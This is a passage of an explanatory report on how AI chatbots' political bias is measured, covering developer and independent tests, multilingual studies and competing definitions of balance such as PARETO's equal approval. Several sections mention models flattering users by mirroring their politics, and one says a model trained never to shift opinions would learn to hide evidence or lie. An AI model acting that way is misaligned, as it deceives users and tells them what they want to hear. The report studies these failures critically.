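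As graders, GPT-5 and Claude disagreed most about Llama 4. In an appendix, Anthropic explains that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of answers when one of them only said that the issue was complex and that people had different views. Claude failed such pairs because that answer hadn't done what the user asked. The two graders disagreed about whether even-handedness requires helping both sides equally or only being equally polite to them.

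The test can also miss a captured term. Suppose a model writes one essay for stricter border control and one against it, and uses "undocumented immigrants" in both. If the essays have similar depth and evidence, they should pass, even though the first uses the other side's term.

Newer Claude models score close to the maximum. Without a system prompt, Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3 percent for even-handedness, compared with 94.9 percent for Mythos 5, and its refusal rate was 2.1 percent, compared with 5.1 percent. Anthropic attributes the gain in even-handedness to improvement on two kinds of request, those for funny stories that argue a position and those for attempts to convince the user. A score of 98.3 percent is equivalent to failing about 23 of the 1,350 pairs, which leaves little room to distinguish between good models. In June 2026, Claude Sonnet 5 scored within about a percentage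 point of two other Claude models. Anthropic notes that routine updates to the test change older models' scores, so only results from the same report are comparable.

### OpenAI's five kinds of bias

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions. Each of its 100 topics has a neutral question, plus a mildly slanted one and an emotionally charged one from each side. On immigration, the charged liberal question includes the phrase "racist border militarization", and the charged conservative one includes the claim that the country "is being invaded". GPT-5 grades the answers for five kinds of bias. The examples in this table are invented, for a user who asks why the government robs families with a death tax.

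| Kind of bias | An answer that would lose marks |
| --- | --- |
| User invalidation | Puts the user's phrase in scare quotes to dismiss it |
| User escalation | Agrees that the tax is shameless theft from grieving families |
| Personal political expression | "I think Congress should repeal it" |
| Asymmetric coverage | Gives three reasons to repeal the tax and none to keep it |
| Political refusal | Declines to discuss taxes |

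The first two concern wording most directly. Under them, a model shouldn't mock the phrase "death tax" or amplify the anger behind it. It is less clear whether it would lose marks for simply using the phrase as the tax's ordinary name.

Scores run from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. Among older models, the worst scores were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and OpenAI says GPT-5 scored about 30 percent lower. Even OpenAI's own reference answers scored above zero. The scores are useful for comparing versions of a model, but it is hard to say what a score of 0.1 means for someone reading an answer.

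OpenAI found that neutral and mildly slanted questions produced little bias, and that charged liberal questions reduced the models' objectivity the most. This seems to conflict with Törnberg and Schimmel's finding that models move much further for conservative users than for progressive ones. Both could be true if models start left of centre. For example, if the centre is 0 and a model's usual answer is −2, a liberal question that moves the answer by 1 takes it to −3, and a conservative question that moves it by 4 takes it to +2. The conservative question moves the answer more but leaves it closer to the centre. This explanation is only a guess, and it fits poorly with OpenAI's finding of little bias on neutral questions.

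OpenAI also estimated that less than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT answers show signs of political bias. Most ChatGPT answers have nothing to do with politics. If one answer in 200 were political, up to 2 percent of political answers could show signs of bias under the same estimate.

### What readers notice

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked 24 models from eight companies 30 political questions, then had 10,007 Americans compare pairs of answers, making about 180,000 judgments. These readers saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions, and one widely used model's answers as left-leaning on 24. Republicans perceived a stronger slant than Democrats did, but Democrats also perceived one in models from seven of the eight companies. According to Harrison, readers thought OpenAI's models had the strongest slant, four times that of Google's, which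 had the weakest. They rated xAI's models second for slant, despite the company's promises of unbiased answers.

Readers can respond to things that a word list misses. One of Alibaba's models argued for abolishing the death penalty on the grounds that human life is always valuable, without mentioning victims' families or deterrence. Readers rated the answer as left-leaning, although it contained no obvious contested term.

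The instruction to be neutral reduced the slant readers saw and, on average, made them more interested in using the model again. The new answers contained more words like "complex", "careful" and "sides", so part of the improvement may come from tone. Hall accepts that readers' perceptions can conflict with the facts, and that some facts or principles should outweigh perceived slant. The team also found that models are poor at predicting whether people will see another model's answer as biased, which is a problem for every test here that uses a model as grader.

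Schaul (2026) put the same study's questions to newer models in June 2026 for the *Washington Post* article *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, with a limit of 30 words per answer, and marked the phrases that supported left-leaning or right-leaning positions. OpenAI's model gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 percent of its answers and only right-leaning arguments in one answer. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* identifies the model as GPT-5.5 and reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides in 93 percent of answers. Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model but gave left-leaning ones more often. Arya, a chatbot that the right-wing social network Gab says it built on conservative principles, also gave left-leaning answers more often than right-leaning ones.

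The *Post* asked each question five times and had another model classify the answers. That model agreed with Schaul in 98 percent of cases, which makes it less likely that one reporter's judgment about what counts as left-leaning affected the results. The 30-word limit is a more serious concern. Anthropic told the *Post* that Claude normally has more room for context, and both OpenAI and Google said they couldn't reproduce the one-sided answers. Gemini's answers show that 30 words can be enough to give two sides. But Gemini also gave both sides on whether the United States should conquer territory for resources, and the *Post*'s method counts that the same way as giving both sides on taxes.

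### Does language matter more than the choice of model?

Most of these tests use only one language. Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026), in *Clash of Languages*, tested 11 models in 16 languages on 14 topics, which gives 2,464 combinations. For each combination, they found what they call the neutral point:

1. They had the model write ten passages supporting one side of the topic, ten opposing it and ten from neutral requests, all in response to prompts in the same language.
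2. They converted each passage into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning.
3. They trained a simple classifier to separate the supporting passages from the opposing ones.
4. They used the classifier to score the neutral passages from −1, like the model's own opposing passages, to +1, like its supporting ones. The average, after some rescaling, is the neutral point.

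The model's own arguments define the scale, so there is no need to decide what is left-wing in Thailand or Brazil. This also means the neutral point can move if either the neutral passages change or the model writes a different case for one of the sides.

About 88 percent of the variation in scores was between passages with the same model, language and topic but different prompts, so a single answer is weak evidence about a model. Of the remaining 12 percent, which was systematic, language and its interactions accounted for 62 percent (around 7 percent of all the variation), topic for 26 percent and the choice of model for 12 percent. No language was more conservative on every topic. The effect of language was largest for democracy and gender and smallest for renewable energy.

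Translation could explain some of the effect of language. The researchers translated each prompt's phrases only once, so the measured effect of a language includes the effect of the particular words chosen. Replacing one word in a neutral prompt with a near-synonym moved the neutral point by 0.16, compared with 0.28 for changing the language and 0.09 for changing the model, so translation is less likely to explain the whole effect. Human readers agreed only moderately with the scores for individual passages, with correlations of 0.31 to 0.37, compared with 0.64 between readers. Readers and scores agreed better on averages for whole topics.

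The team also used Anthropic's approach to compare supporting and opposing passages, with a Gemini model as grader. It rated 14.5 percent of pairs unequal. For all 11 models, unequal pairs were most common on gender, immigration and climate change, where only 60 to 75 percent of pairs passed as equal. Unequal pairs favoured the supporting side 11.5 times as often as the opposing one. On these three topics the supporting side argued for gender policies, migration and environmental policies, so the imbalance usually favoured progressives.

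Lim and Röttger (2026), in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, studied only English and Chinese but measured support directly. They combined 60 issues from American and Chinese news, half about each country, with 100 IssueBench templates. The next table gives the percentage of answers that expressed only support for the issue, such as a country's policy or position.

| Model | China issues, in English | China issues, in Chinese | US issues, in English | US issues, in Chinese |
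| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.0 | 22.1 | 10.2 | 18.5 |
| Llama 3.3 | 7.0 | 16.7 | 10.7 | 15.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10.9 | 30.2 | 6.1 | 11.1 |
| Qwen 3 | 6.3 | 29.5 | 4.1 | 9.2 |

All four models were more supportive on both countries' issues when writing in Chinese than in English, but the increase was larger on Chinese issues. A model's country of origin mattered more for criticism of the United States. On American issues, the share of DeepSeek's answers that were mostly or only against rose from 19 percent in English to 30 percent in Chinese, and Qwen's rose by a similar amount. The share fell slightly for the two American models.

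The human checks here are stronger than in the Swedish study. Two people per language labelled 500 answers in total, and a third resolved their disagreements. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the grader in both studies, matched these labels better than five other models, scoring 0.81 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both missed labels and false alarms.

Language had a larger effect than the model's country of origin in this study too, but only by about a fifth. The choice of issues probably explains why the gap is much smaller than in *Clash of Languages*. Lim and Röttger included subjects like Taiwan and the treatment of Uyghurs, on which Chinese and American developers have strong reasons to differ. The 14 topics that Amayuelas and colleagues used included public transport, where developers have no such reason to disagree.

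### Why the rankings conflict

Four developers appear in most of these tests, and their order changes from one to the next.

| Test | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic | xAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, January 2025 | GPT-4o among the most biased | Gemma 1.1 least biased, Gemini 1.5 among the most biased | Claude 3.5 Sonnet sixth-least biased | Grok second-least biased |
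| Readers' perceptions, May 2025 | Strongest left slant | Weakest slant | Between xAI and Google | Second-strongest left slant |
| Paired Prompts, November 2025 | 89% even-handed | 97% | 94% and 95% | 96% |
| *Washington Post*, June 2026 | Only left-leaning arguments in 80% of answers | Both sides in 93% | Less one-sided than OpenAI | Most right-leaning answers, but more left-leaning ones |
| Swedish writing tasks, August 2026 | Neutral on 77 of 107 proposals | Neutral on 43 | Neutral on 31 | Neutral on 9, and the most conservative on migration and gender |

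The *Post* and the Swedish researchers tested OpenAI's models within about two months of each other, so their results probably differ more because of the prompts than because the models changed. The *Post* asked for very short answers to questions like whether to abolish the electoral college. The Swedish researchers asked for essays, speeches and briefings, which gave the models room to add the other side. Length can't be the whole explanation, because Westwood, Grimmer and Hall allowed longer answers and their readers still found OpenAI's models the most slanted. A model may give a verdict when asked "Should we abolish the electoral college?" but give information when told "Write a report on abolishing the electoral college." The Swedish study also covered a different country's politics in a different language.

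A test can also differ from ordinary use because chatbots remember earlier conversations. In the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), 160 ChatGPT users in five American states asked the same election questions with memory on and off. With memory on, answers moved towards the user's own party by only 0.10 standard deviations. Two graders found an outright voting recommendation in 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. An effect of memory this small would hardly change any of the rankings above, though the results are preliminary and cover only the last days before the 2026 midterms.

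Models from the same company can differ widely in political bias. In the table's first row, Google made both the least biased chatbot and two of the most biased. Grok is listed as left-leaning in 2025 and conservative in Sweden in 2026. xAI had released several versions in between and had repeatedly changed the instructions for its public chatbot. The Swedish researchers sent their prompts through an API rather than xAI's app, so the app's instructions probably don't explain the conservative answers.

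Amayuelas and colleagues tried three graders on the same pairs, and the share they passed ranged from 85.9 to 97.2 percent. That range is wider than the gap between first and fifth place in Anthropic's 2025 results. Since one grader scored all six models in those results, their order may still be right, but comparing 95 percent from one grader with 90 percent from another makes no sense. All three graders agreed on which topics were worst and which side benefited, so these findings are more reliable than the overall pass rate.

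The most basic conflict between the measures is over what counts as bias. A model could write equally good essays for and against the death penalty but always reply "abolish it" when asked what the law should be. It would do well on most of Anthropic's pairs and badly in the *Post*'s test, and both results would be correct. A model that declines to give any opinion but writes weak essays for conservative positions would get the opposite results. Readers' perceptions measure something else, because an answer can treat both sides fairly and still seem slanted to most people.

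Despite these differences, American tests of which side a chatbot takes by default have mostly found a left lean, whether they relied on questionnaires, graders or members of the public. The size of the lean and the ranking of companies by lean are much less certain.

### Can companies grade themselves?

Anthropic and OpenAI each wrote the questions, defined bias and supplied the main grader for tests of their own models. OpenAI based its grading instructions on reference answers that follow its Model Spec. If an example in the Model Spec is slanted, like its sample answer on taxing the wealthy, a model that imitates the slant could score well. As in the SpecEval audit, a company's own grader may also accept contested terms that it and the tested model both use.

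The test conditions can also favour the company running the test. In November 2025, Anthropic ran its Claude models with a system prompt that told them to be even-handed, but ran GPT-5 and Gemini without one because it used other companies' system prompts only where they were public. It acknowledged that such prompts can noticeably change the results. Gemini still came first, but GPT-5's lower score could partly reflect the missing prompt.

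Anthropic's results are easier to defend than OpenAI's in one respect, because Anthropic published its prompts and grading instructions, and anyone can run them with a different grader or system prompt. OpenAI published only sample questions and a simplified version of its instructions, which isn't enough to repeat the test. Anthropic also scored two competitors slightly above its own models. When GPT-5 graded the models, its scores had a correlation of 0.86 with Claude's.

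Developers can train models to do well on a published test. Anthropic already trains Claude to be even-handed, so the rise to 98.3 percent could reflect fairer treatment in general or better performance on these kinds of prompts. New prompts from outside the company would help to distinguish between these explanations. Amayuelas and colleagues took a step toward this by using Anthropic's approach with different prompts, but their average of 85.5 percent isn't directly comparable because they also used a different grader and mostly other companies' models. They also broke down their results by topic and found a weakness on immigration, gender and climate change, which a single average over 150 topics could easily hide.

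## What makes an answer balanced, and when is balance wrong?

Tests of political bias disagree partly because they are based on different ideas of a fair answer. Researchers have also tried to define balance directly, but their definitions can favour different answers to the same question. All these definitions need limits, because on some questions one side is wrong.

### Why full neutrality is out of reach

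*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) argues that no answer can be completely neutral. Wanting neutrality already reflects values such as tolerance and civility. There is no neutral midpoint between left and right, because moderates have political positions too. Saying nothing isn't neutral either, because silence tends to favour the stronger side. But the philosopher Joseph Raz pointed out that neutrality can be a matter of degree, so the paper lists eight ways to approximate it.

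| Approximation | What happens | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refusal | The model declines to answer | People may miss information they need, such as what their rights are |
| Avoidance | The model gives related facts without answering | A fact can sound like an endorsement |
| Reasonable pluralism | The model presents all reasonable views | Answers get long, and weak views can look as good as strong ones |
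| Output transparency | The model takes a side and labels its bias | The answer can still sway people |
| Uniform neutrality | The model treats all users and comparable topics alike | Answers can't suit individual users |
| Reflective neutrality | The model mirrors each user's politics | Users hear their own views repeated |
| System transparency | The developer publishes the model's leanings | Users who know about a bias can still be influenced by it |
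| Neutrality through diversity | Users choose among models with different leanings | Most current models lean the same way |

Some of these kinds of neutrality contradict each other. Uniform neutrality gives everyone the same answer, while reflective neutrality gives opposite answers to people on opposite sides. Reflective neutrality is hardly neutral, because it is the same behaviour that Törnberg and Schimmel measured as sycophancy.

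Reasonable pluralism is the most useful of the eight for a single answer to a disputed question. Larry Sanger, a co-founder of Wikipedia, defines neutral writing similarly, as laying out all sides of a disputed question without implying that any is correct. But a duty to present several views can backfire. From 1949 the Fairness Doctrine required American broadcasters to cover controversial issues and include contrasting views. Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* reports that many people believe the rule led stations to avoid those issues, and that critics of neutrality warned about giving fringe views equal airtime.

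### Counting the views in an answer

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) calls this kind of balance Overton pluralism, after the Overton window (the range of opinions a society treats as acceptable). A view counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population" would agree with it.

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, turned the idea into a score:

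coverage = views the answer represents / views in the window

The views came from 1,208 Americans, who wrote their opinions on some of 60 questions and voted on one another's statements. People who voted alike were grouped together. Participants also rated, from 1 to 5, how well answers from eight models represented their perspective. A view counted as covered if its group gave the answer an average rating of at least 4.

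On gun control, the voting produced six views. Suppose an answer represents only people who want stricter laws (61 percent of participants) and people who want some regulation but also affirm gun rights (about 5 percent). Its coverage is 2/6, or 0.33. Weighting each view by its share of participants raises the score to about 0.66.

The models averaged between 0.35 and 0.41. Counting a view as covered when any of the eight models represented it would raise the score to only 0.69. Part of the shortfall may come from the threshold, because people who share a view don't always agree on whether an answer represents it. In the version weighted by people, the models averaged 0.48, less than the 0.52 a model would get by satisfying only the largest group on each question.

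Adding a view to an answer never lowers its coverage, even if nobody holds that view. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore recommends also measuring validity, the share of an answer's views that people hold. If people hold six views and an answer gives four of them plus one the model invented, its coverage is 4/6 (0.67) and its validity is 4/5 (0.80).

Covering more views may not make an answer look more neutral. Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared their coverage scores with the slant readers perceived in a study by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, using the seven models and 15 questions the studies shared. Models with higher coverage tended to look more slanted, with a correlation of −0.41. OpenAI's o4-mini had the highest coverage on these questions, but readers ranked it the second most slanted model. With only seven models, this correlation could easily be due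 to chance. Still, the idea is plausible because a bland answer can avoid offending anyone while representing hardly anyone's view.

### Equal approval from both sides

Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, proposed asking people on each side whether an answer fairly includes their perspective, however it affects their opinions. Stray had first considered a model that never changes anyone's political views, which a developer could train by penalising any change in how people intend to vote after talking to it. But good evidence changes minds, so the model would learn to hide it, argue against it or lie.

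*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) formally defines this as maximum equal approval. Let s₁ and s₂ be each side's approval of an answer, from 0 to 1. An answer is on the Pareto frontier if no other answer gets more approval from one side without getting less from the other. The neutral answer is the one on the frontier with the smallest gap, |s₁ − s₂|.

| Answer | Approval from side 1 | Approval from side 2 | Gap | On the frontier? |
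| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 | Yes |
| B | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.02 | Yes |
| C | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | No, both sides prefer B |

B is the neutral answer. C has no gap between the two sides' approval, but both sides prefer B. Without the frontier requirement, a developer could get a perfect score with answers that both sides dislike equally.

The choice of rule can matter when researchers have tested only a few answers. Suppose there are just two answers. Approval from sides 1 and 2 is 0.70 and 0.60 for the first, and 0.58 and 0.61 for the second. Both answers are on the frontier. The smallest-gap rule picks the second, even though side 1's approval is 0.12 lower than for the first and side 2's is only 0.01 higher. A rule that maximises the approval of the less satisfied side would pick the first. Stray and colleagues show that the two rules agree if answers can vary almost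 continuously, and the choice between them made little difference in their data.

### The PARETO study

Stray and colleagues then tested the definition on 20 American issues, including abortion, gun control and deportation. For each issue, they chose one survey question to divide people into two sides. They also took ten questions from Reddit posts, ranging from neutral to strongly charged in either direction, and edited them lightly. One charged question was whether immigration officers can arrest a neighbour who slammed a door while speaking Spanish.

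Five models answered each question in about 150 words. GPT-5.4 also wrote an argument for each side and a balanced answer. The balanced answer opened by acknowledging several perspectives, gave shorter versions of the two arguments in paragraphs of equal length, and closed by describing the trade-offs without taking a side. There were 1,600 answers in total. The 7,434 participants each stated their position on four issues, read one answer on each without knowing which model had written it, and rated it on seven statements. The resulting dataset, PARETO, contains 208,152 ratings.

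The main statement was "I approve of this AI response", scored from 0 for "strongly disagree" to 1 for "strongly agree". The last column shows how often each kind of answer was the neutral one under the definition.

| Answer | Approval, conservative side | Approval, liberal side | Neutral answer on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 10% of issues |
| Gemini 3 Flash, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 15% |
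| GPT-5.4, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 15% |
| Grok 4.1, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0% |
| Llama Maverick, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4, conservative argument | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4, liberal argument | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 60% |

The balanced answers had an average gap of 0.01, well under Stray and colleagues' headline figure of 5 percent. They scored about 0.06, or 8 percent, lower than an answer that took the reader's side. All the default answers except Grok's leaned liberal, GPT's most of all. Like answer C in the earlier example, Grok's answers got almost equal approval from both sides, but they were on the frontier for only 5 percent of issues because other answers usually did better with both sides.

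The results behind these averages varied by issue. Most of the default answers were more popular with conservatives on school vouchers and on whether the First Amendment should protect hate speech. Grok's default answers leaned liberal on abortion and conservative on deportation. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26 percent lower for balanced answers than for answers that agreed with them. On moving police funding to social services, liberals' approval was 14 percent lower for balanced answers than for ones that agreed with them. Stray and colleagues attribute these drops to people disliking any mention of the other side.

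On every issue, at least one answer scored above 0.60 with both sides, which Stray and colleagues call high approval. But 0.50 means "neither agree nor disagree" and 0.75 means "agree", so even the balanced answers received only mild approval. Readers gave answers that argued against their side 0.47 or 0.48, which is close to neutral. People paid to rate answers to other people's questions may be more patient than people arguing with a chatbot about their own. The study also can't show whether partisans would keep using a balanced model if another one agreed with them, because nobody had to choose.

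Readers approved of answers to charged questions less than answers to neutral ones, especially when the answers were the models' defaults. The models may have handled the charged questions worse, or readers may have rated the answers lower because they disliked the questions.

The balanced answers succeeded, which is good evidence for the format but little evidence about GPT-5.4 itself, because no other model received the same instructions. Asking a model to write each side's case separately and then combine them seems to work better than letting it find a balance on its own.

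### What participants criticised

Participants also explained what they liked and disliked. Stray and colleagues examined the comments from people whose average rating was 0.25 or lower. Ratings this low occurred in 8 percent of cases overall and 4 percent of cases with balanced answers. A language model sorted the comments by complaint, and one comment could contain several complaints.

| Complaint | Share of disliked default answers | Share of disliked balanced answers |
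| --- | --- | --- |
| One-sided | 49% | 45% |
| Oversimplified | 43% | 45% |
| Ignored the user's perspective or context | 26% | 23% |
| Unclear or incoherent | 10% | 20% |
| Generic | 15% | 18% |
| False balance | 6% | 10% |

The figures for balanced answers come from only about 150 comments, but 45 percent of these critics called an answer one-sided when it gave both sides equal space. Psychologists call this the hostile media effect, in which people with strong opinions see even-handed coverage as biased against them. Other critics objected to balance itself, including one who wrote about school vouchers that "There are not two sides of this coin".

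Some participants complained about how an answer framed the issue. They disliked answers that applied cost-benefit analysis to moral questions, and answers on diversity that discussed only women. One objected to Claude calling the opposing view on birthright citizenship "deeply difficult to defend". Checking answers against a list of contested terms would not reveal any of these faults.

PARETO's own questions also contain contested language. The question about transgender athletes refers to "the sex they were assigned at birth", although many people who support restrictions on these athletes would say doctors observe a baby's sex rather than assign it. On guns, participants chose between policies that "impose" stricter control and ones that "protect" broad rights. This wording could affect which side people choose. Researchers could use the method to compare labels by having both sides rate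 answers that differ only in one contested term, but PARETO didn't do this.

### Facts, values and false balance

Stray and colleagues chose issues that depend on values. On a question of fact, an answer that pleases both sides may be wrong. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) defines false balance as presenting opposing views as equally credible even though the evidence clearly favours one. Writers often do this in a sincere attempt to be fair, by applying a rule meant for opinions to facts.

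| | Factual dispute | Value dispute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Example | Is human activity the main cause of recent global warming? | Should the government tax carbon emissions? |
| What could settle it | Measurements and studies | No study alone, although facts matter |
| What earns a view space | The evidence for it | A substantial group of people who hold it |
| A good answer | States the finding and how certain it is | Gives each side's best case |
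| A common error | Treating a settled question as open | Presenting one side's priorities as facts |

False balance can mislead people even when they know how many experts hold each view. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, showed participants how many experts on a panel took each position on an economic question. Some participants also read one comment from each side. Those who read the comments perceived less agreement among the experts than the others did and were worse at telling issues with a strong consensus from those without one. Pacific Standard's *Consensus Is No Match for False Balance* reports that they were about a third less likely to believe there was a consensus. A chatbot answer with one paragraph for each side could have the same effect, even if it mentions that most experts agree.

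In three experiments on climate change, Imundo and Rapp found that reading contrarian claims lowered people's estimates of expert agreement, even when the consensus view appeared alongside them. People who then read a statement about the weight of evidence showed no such drop. Koehler's result seems to conflict with this, perhaps because Koehler gave people a table of numbers rather than a statement of what the evidence showed. An answer should probably state the conclusion in words, after any account of the minority view.

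Equal approval is a bad test for factual questions. Suppose most people on one side believe something false. A correct answer gets approval of 0.90 from the other side and 0.30 from theirs, while an answer that falsely says experts disagree gets 0.55 from both. Both answers are on the frontier, and the equal-approval rule selects the false one. Stray and colleagues expect people to object to misleading arguments, which would push answers towards accuracy, but they haven't tested this. Such objections are least likely to correct answers where a false belief has become part of a side's identity. The definition of a reasonable view in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* has the same problem, because a view qualifies if enough people hold it, whatever the evidence.

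Politicians can make a settled question look open. *Paracetamol in pregnancy*, a medical review, criticises news coverage that presented an American president's September 2025 warning about the drug and scientists' rebuttals as equally valid. A model should report that the president gave the warning but should not treat it as evidence about the drug.

Separating facts from values doesn't cover every case. Whether slavery was wrong is a question of value, but a balanced answer would be absurd. OpenAI's rules make an exception for fundamental human rights violations, and the other definitions can usually exclude views such as support for slavery because hardly anyone holds them. Models sometimes give balanced answers to these questions anyway. Fisher and colleagues asked older models about statements based on the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave several viewpoints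 in 68.8 percent of its answers and avoided the question in another 16.7 percent, while GPT-4o answered 64.6 percent directly.

A user who doubts the consensus might also push a model into false balance. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (Cheon, 2026) tested this with three small open models on climate change, vaccines and evolution. None became more even-handed when a user expressed strong doubt, and on climate, Llama used almost three times as much language asserting the consensus. But on vaccines, Llama's rebuttals of myths became weaker. When a user grew more sceptical about climate over five turns, Llama stated facts less firmly but rejected myths more firmly. These results come mostly from counting phrases in older models' answers, so they are more useful for deciding what to test in current chatbots than for predicting how those chatbots behave.

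### Splitting a mixed question

Most political questions combine facts and values. Suppose a user asks, "Shouldn't we deport more illegal immigrants, since they commit so much crime?" The question contains three claims, and each needs a different kind of answer:

1. **These immigrants commit a lot of crime.** This is a factual claim, and most research contradicts it for immigrants in general. The answer should say so and add that data on people without legal status is thinner.
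2. **More deportations would reduce crime.** This is also factual but harder to establish, because it depends on whom the government deports. The answer should describe the evidence and how uncertain it is.
3. **The government should deport more people.** This depends on values. The answer should give the best case for enforcing the law and the best case for letting people stay.

The facts don't decide the third claim. Someone can accept that crime rates are low and still think that people who break immigration law should leave, or think the rates are high and still oppose deporting people who have committed no other offence. If a model corrects the claim about crime and stops there, its answer implies that the case for deportation has failed.

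Sometimes a single word makes it hard to separate facts from values. "Is an embryo a human life?" could be about biology or about moral status, and the two sides of the abortion debate disagree about which matters. A good answer says that the embryo is living and human in the biological sense, then explains why people disagree about whether it has a right to life. Stray and colleagues suspect that most factual disputes are about which sources to trust and how to interpret them. That is a good reason to explain where the evidence comes from, but some sources are still more reliable than others.

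### When official names are disputed

Using the official name for a place seems neutral only when governments agree on the name. In January 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to call the Gulf of Mexico the "Gulf of America". Mexico kept the old name. The Associated Press also kept it, because other countries border the gulf, but mentioned the new one. It adopted Trump's change from Denali to Mount McKinley because that mountain is entirely within the United States.

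A model can treat such a name as a question that is partly factual and partly political. It can state directly which government uses which name and since when, and give the arguments about which name people ought to use. In the rest of the answer, a sensible default is to use the name that the reader is most likely to recognise and mention once the alternative and who uses it. Following the AP's distinction, a government's choice should count for more if nobody else has a claim to the place.

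This default isn't fully neutral, and it will give different results in different languages. An English answer about the islands that Britain and Argentina both claim would normally use "Falkland Islands", and a Spanish one "Islas Malvinas". Using both names throughout treats the sides more equally but is tiring to read. It is worth doing when the answer is about the dispute itself, but giving both names once is enough in an answer about the islands' penguins.

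Researchers don't appear to have tested how models handle official renamings. The closest evidence is from *Same question, different history* (2026), which examines national disputes over credit for inventions, such as whether the Wright brothers or the Brazilian Alberto Santos-Dumont invented the aeroplane. When a question named nobody, 11.2 percent of answers left out all the rival claimants, compared with 3.1 percent when it named two. Models were also more likely to mention a claimant if the question was in the language associated with that person. If place names work the same way, a user who asks only about the "Gulf of America" may not learn that other countries use another name.

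### Does approval reward flattery?

One objection to equal approval is that people approve of answers that agree with them, and PARETO supports this. Readers gave about 0.75 to answers on their own side and just under 0.70 to balanced ones. They also rated the two kinds about equally fair, so they hardly noticed bias in their own favour. A developer who maximised each user's approval would want the model to guess the user's politics and argue for them.

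Equal approval prevents flattery only if both sides rate the same answer, because flattering one side then lowers approval from the other. This fails if the model gives different answers to different users, which models do. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* reports that answers cover fewer views once a user reveals a belief. A good test would therefore include questions in which the user states a political position, and have both sides rate every answer.

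A model trained long enough to maximise approval from both sides might also learn to write answers that sound respectful to everyone and tell them nothing. PARETO's readers did complain about generic answers, but all the answers they read were short, and nobody had trained a model to maximise their approval. Measuring coverage as well as approval would make such empty answers easier to catch.

### Who counts as a side?

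PARETO divides people into two sides on each issue, but Poole-Dayan and colleagues found six views on gun control. Someone who wanted stricter laws but also strong gun rights had to choose a side. Stray and colleagues avoid one common simplification by dividing people by their view on each issue rather than by party. Most participants took the liberal side on some of their four issues and the conservative side on others, and opinions on labour unions and the death penalty had little to do with the usual left-right divide.

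Under one proposal for including more sides, an answer with room for *k* positions should give one to every group of at least *n/k* people with similar opinions, where *n* is the population. A group would need half the population to be sure of a place in an answer with two positions, and about 17 percent in an answer with six. A view held by 5 percent of people would be guaranteed a place only if the answer had room for 20 positions, which would leave seven or eight words for each in a 150-word answer.

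An answer has to leave out some views, and it is better to choose them by a published rule than to depend on whichever views the model happens to reproduce. Coverage and equal approval can be used together, since coverage shows which groups' views are missing and equal approval shows whether adding them makes the answer worse for everyone else.

Critics of formal equality argue that giving a strong group and a weak one equal weight preserves the imbalance of power between them. Stray and colleagues reply that equal approval helps small groups, because a side with 20 percent of the population counts as much as one with 80 percent. They add that people often disagree about which side is more powerful. These are fair points, but they make the decision about who counts as a side more important, since a small group gains a lot of influence by qualifying.

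### What happens when the centre moves?

Poole-Dayan and colleagues accept that the range of reasonable views differs between societies and changes over time, so benchmarks need updating. Equal approval is less sensitive to some changes than coverage weighted by how many people hold each view. If support for stricter gun laws rose from 61 to 75 percent, an answer representing only those supporters would score higher on weighted coverage, but equal approval would still weight the two sides equally.

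It is more sensitive to how demanding each side is. Take answers A (0.80, 0.40) and B (0.62, 0.60) again, and add D (0.50, 0.70). B is the neutral answer. Now suppose people on side 2 become less willing to accept any answer that includes the other side's case, and their approval of B falls to 0.35. B drops off the frontier, because both sides now prefer A. D has a smaller gap than A, so the rule picks D, which favours side 2, and that side gains by being less willing to compromise. People could also lower their ratings deliberately if they knew that a developer was using them, although PARETO's participants had no reason to.

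The definition is still useful despite this problem, since any measure based on what people accept will change as their views change. But a developer should compare new ratings with old ones before treating a shift as the new centre, and should not let ratings decide the factual parts of an answer. Sanger concedes that neutrality towards every culture and every period is practically impossible. A developer whose model serves many countries therefore has to say whose opinions it used to define the sides, and when it collected them.

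## How should guidelines for annotators handle contested terms?

A developer that has chosen a definition of balance still has to explain it to the annotators who write and rate examples. Annotators have political views, and their guidelines often depend on words like "harmful" and "controversial", which people interpret differently depending on their politics. Newspaper and encyclopaedia editors faced this problem long before AI companies, and several of their rules would work for annotators too.

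### Do raters' politics change their labels?

In two online studies reported in *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap and colleagues found that more conservative raters were less likely to call anti-Black language toxic and more likely to call African American English toxic. Raters who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs showed the same pattern.

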